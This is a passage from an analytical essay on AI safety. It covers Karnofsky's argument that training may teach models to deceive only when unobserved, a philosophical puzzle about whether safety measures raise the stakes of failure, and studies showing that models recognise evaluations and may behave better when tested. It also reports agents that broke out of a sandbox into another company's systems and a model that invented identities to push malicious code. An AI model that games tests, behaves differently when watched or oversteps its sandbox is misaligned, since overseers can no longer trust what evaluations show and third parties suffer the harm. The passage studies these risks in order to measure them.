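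This account is convincing about the paperclip robot but much less so about a strategic system, because doing well on increasingly important work is how such a system would gain power. It also assumes that organisations decide when to promote a system. At PocketOS, nobody decided to give the agent power over the live database. The agent got that power through an access token it found in a file.

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky imagines a future in which developers learn from accidents but still fail to prevent catastrophe. Early customer service systems give false information, so companies train them not to, and complaints become rare. Later systems fake research data or steal money, and companies train that away too. Eventually somebody produces a chart showing that worrying incidents have become rarer as systems have become more powerful, and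 suggests that a large enough model should have none.

A colleague objects that the systems may just be getting better at not being caught. Karnofsky gives three explanations for such a chart. Training may have made the systems less deceptive, made them better at deception, or taught them to deceive only when they judge that people won't catch them. The chart would look the same in each case. He calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean for years because he was good at hiding his doping.

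A system that behaves well whenever people might catch it misbehaving could still be useful where people check often. But its good behaviour there gives no assurance about what it will do once people can no longer stop it. Karnofsky compares this problem with that of King Lear, whose daughters flattered him until he had given them his kingdom.

Training a system on known failures can leave similar failures in place, even when the system isn't deceiving anyone. KataGo's developer trained it against the ring attack, but a slightly different ring then beat it. Anyone who sees an old failure disappear should therefore ask whether the system also does well on new variations, even if they don't suspect deception. Karnofsky says that his argument is far from watertight, and that training by trial and error may produce systems that do what people want.

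### The climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, go further and argue that preventing failures could make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. When she is four feet up, she asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her fall from higher up, so it would be kinder not to give it to her.

They apply the same reasoning to AI, in four premises:

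1. A safety failure will happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the outcome to be.
3. With safety measures, AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people shouldn't take those safety measures. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle because the conclusion looks wrong but it is hard to say which premise to give up.

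The argument doesn't depend on deception. In it, an AI "failure" means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, which is far worse than anything that happened at PocketOS or Hugging Face. The argument could extend to smaller failures if a long period without them encouraged people to give AI more power, but it includes no evidence that people respond that way.

Some arithmetic shows how demanding the premises are. If the harm from a failure doubles with each generation of systems, a safety measure that postpones the first failure by three generations makes it eight times as bad. To reduce the expected harm from the first failure, the measure must also have more than a 7/8 (87.5%) chance of preventing it for good.

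Cappelen and colleagues doubt the optimistic view that safety can improve faster than danger grows. They argue that safety has to be nearly perfect while damage can be random, and that safety always depends at some point on fallible people.

A better reply is to make failures less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues discuss handles fixed to the rock, which help a climber go higher but which she can also grab as she falls, and they accept that the handles might be a good idea. Railway's 48-hour delay before a deletion takes effect is similar. It may encourage companies to give agents more work, but it greatly reduces the harm from one kind of mistake. In the example above, a measure that cut the harm from every failure by more than a factor of eight would outweigh a three-generation delay.

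Cappelen and colleagues themselves raise another problem with judging everything by the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and someone can protect only the village. Protecting the village makes the first successful attack much larger, but that person obviously should protect it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI is different because the later disasters aren't certain. The loss of the village might lead the town to take precautions.

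That turns the puzzle into a practical question about how much people learn from a small failure. If they learn a lot, preventing every small failure deprives them of valuable lessons. But they could learn without real accidents by making systems fail in tests, provided the test contains the damage and the system behaves as it would in use. OpenAI's sandbox failed to contain the damage at Hugging Face, and recent models' behaviour in tests is harder to rely on.

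### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI found that the rate at which a model recognised evaluations rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. Test scenarios are often a little artificial, and a more capable model is probably better at noticing this.

Recognising a test isn't treachery. A careful driver knows when she is taking her driving test and drives the same way afterwards. What matters is whether the model behaves differently. Suppose the worst, that it behaves perfectly in every test it recognises and treats all other tests like real use. Then

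rate of misbehaviour in use = rate in tests / (1 − share of tests recognised)

If the model recognises 2% of tests, the test results are almost exactly right. If it recognises 20.6%, misbehaviour is about a quarter more common in use than in tests, which is a small error compared with most others in AI testing. But at 90% misbehaviour is ten times as common in use, and at 99% it is a hundred times as common. So the rise in recognition during that training run is more worrying than the level it reached.

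The formula could be too optimistic in two ways. A model may recognise a test without saying so, and anyone who counts only written mentions will miss those cases. The most dramatic scenarios, which developers use to look for severe misbehaviour, may also be the easiest for a model to recognise as tests.

Apollo Research and OpenAI also tried to train bad behaviour away, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. After training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. The researchers found that this recognition made covert actions less common, and they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

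This is a small example of the pattern in Karnofsky's chart, and the formula helps interpret it. Recognition could explain the whole fall from 13% to 0.4% only if the trained model recognised at least 97% of the tests. That seems very high for a model of that generation, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

Anthropic reported something similar in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document on the model's abilities and safety published at its release in September 2025. In an automated test of its behaviour, the model mentioned in about 13% of conversations that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity they associated with recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, so the ordinary test had made the model look somewhat better than it was. The experiment is also a point in favour of Narayanan and Kapoor, since the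 researchers found this by examining the inside of the system.

Both models are nearly a year old or older, and newer ones may recognise more tests. But neither result shows a model waiting for a chance to seize power. A treacherous turn would need a goal that the model keeps from one situation to the next, and the ability to tell a test from real use. These experiments are good evidence that models have that ability, but they provide little evidence about whether models have such a goal.

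### How to read the breaches of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in fits Bostrom's story badly. In the story, a system strategically behaves well during tests, and its developers release it because of the results. OpenAI's agents instead broke into another company's systems during a test, and METR's investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The breaches may therefore be an early warning. Dangerous behaviour appeared while people could still repair most of the damage, and OpenAI responded by pausing some training and strengthening its monitoring. If so, smaller and clumsier versions of serious failures should usually appear first. Fixing the cause of one failure should also make similar ones rarer, in ordinary use as well as in tests, and developers should notice new problems sooner.

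Another reading of these incidents is that tests and monitoring understate the risk. Hugging Face detected the intruder before OpenAI's alarm went off, and one of Anthropic's three incidents went unnoticed for months. If this reading is right, problems that developers missed will keep coming to light through victims or by luck. Test results will improve faster than behaviour in use, and misbehaviour will be most common where a system has reason to believe that nobody is watching. A serious failure may also occur without a smaller one before it.

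The events so far partly support each reading. OpenAI had warning signs from May onwards, but it missed them or failed to act on them. A small failure works as a warning only if somebody notices it, understands the cause and has the authority to act. OpenAI met those conditions after the break-in, when another company had already suffered some of the harm.

The agents were clumsy, and although the model in the AISI case was more devious, inventing online identities to get malicious code approved, testers still caught it. This offers little reassurance, because people mostly find the clumsy failures. If some systems were already hiding their misbehaviour well, the list of known incidents would look much the same.

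A fall in the number of incidents wouldn't settle the matter either, since it is consistent with both readings. Comparing the rate of misbehaviour in random samples of ordinary use with the rate in tests would be more informative. If both rates fell, the systems would probably be improving, but if only the test rate fell, they would more likely just be getting better at passing tests.

If a model recognises a fifth of its tests and behaves well in those, its rate of misbehaviour would be only about 25% higher in ordinary use than in testing. Detecting that gap reliably would take roughly 300 incidents in each sample, whereas a tenfold gap could be detected after about 20 incidents in ordinary use. Larger gaps are more dangerous but also easier to measure, as long as reviewers can recognise the misbehaviour.
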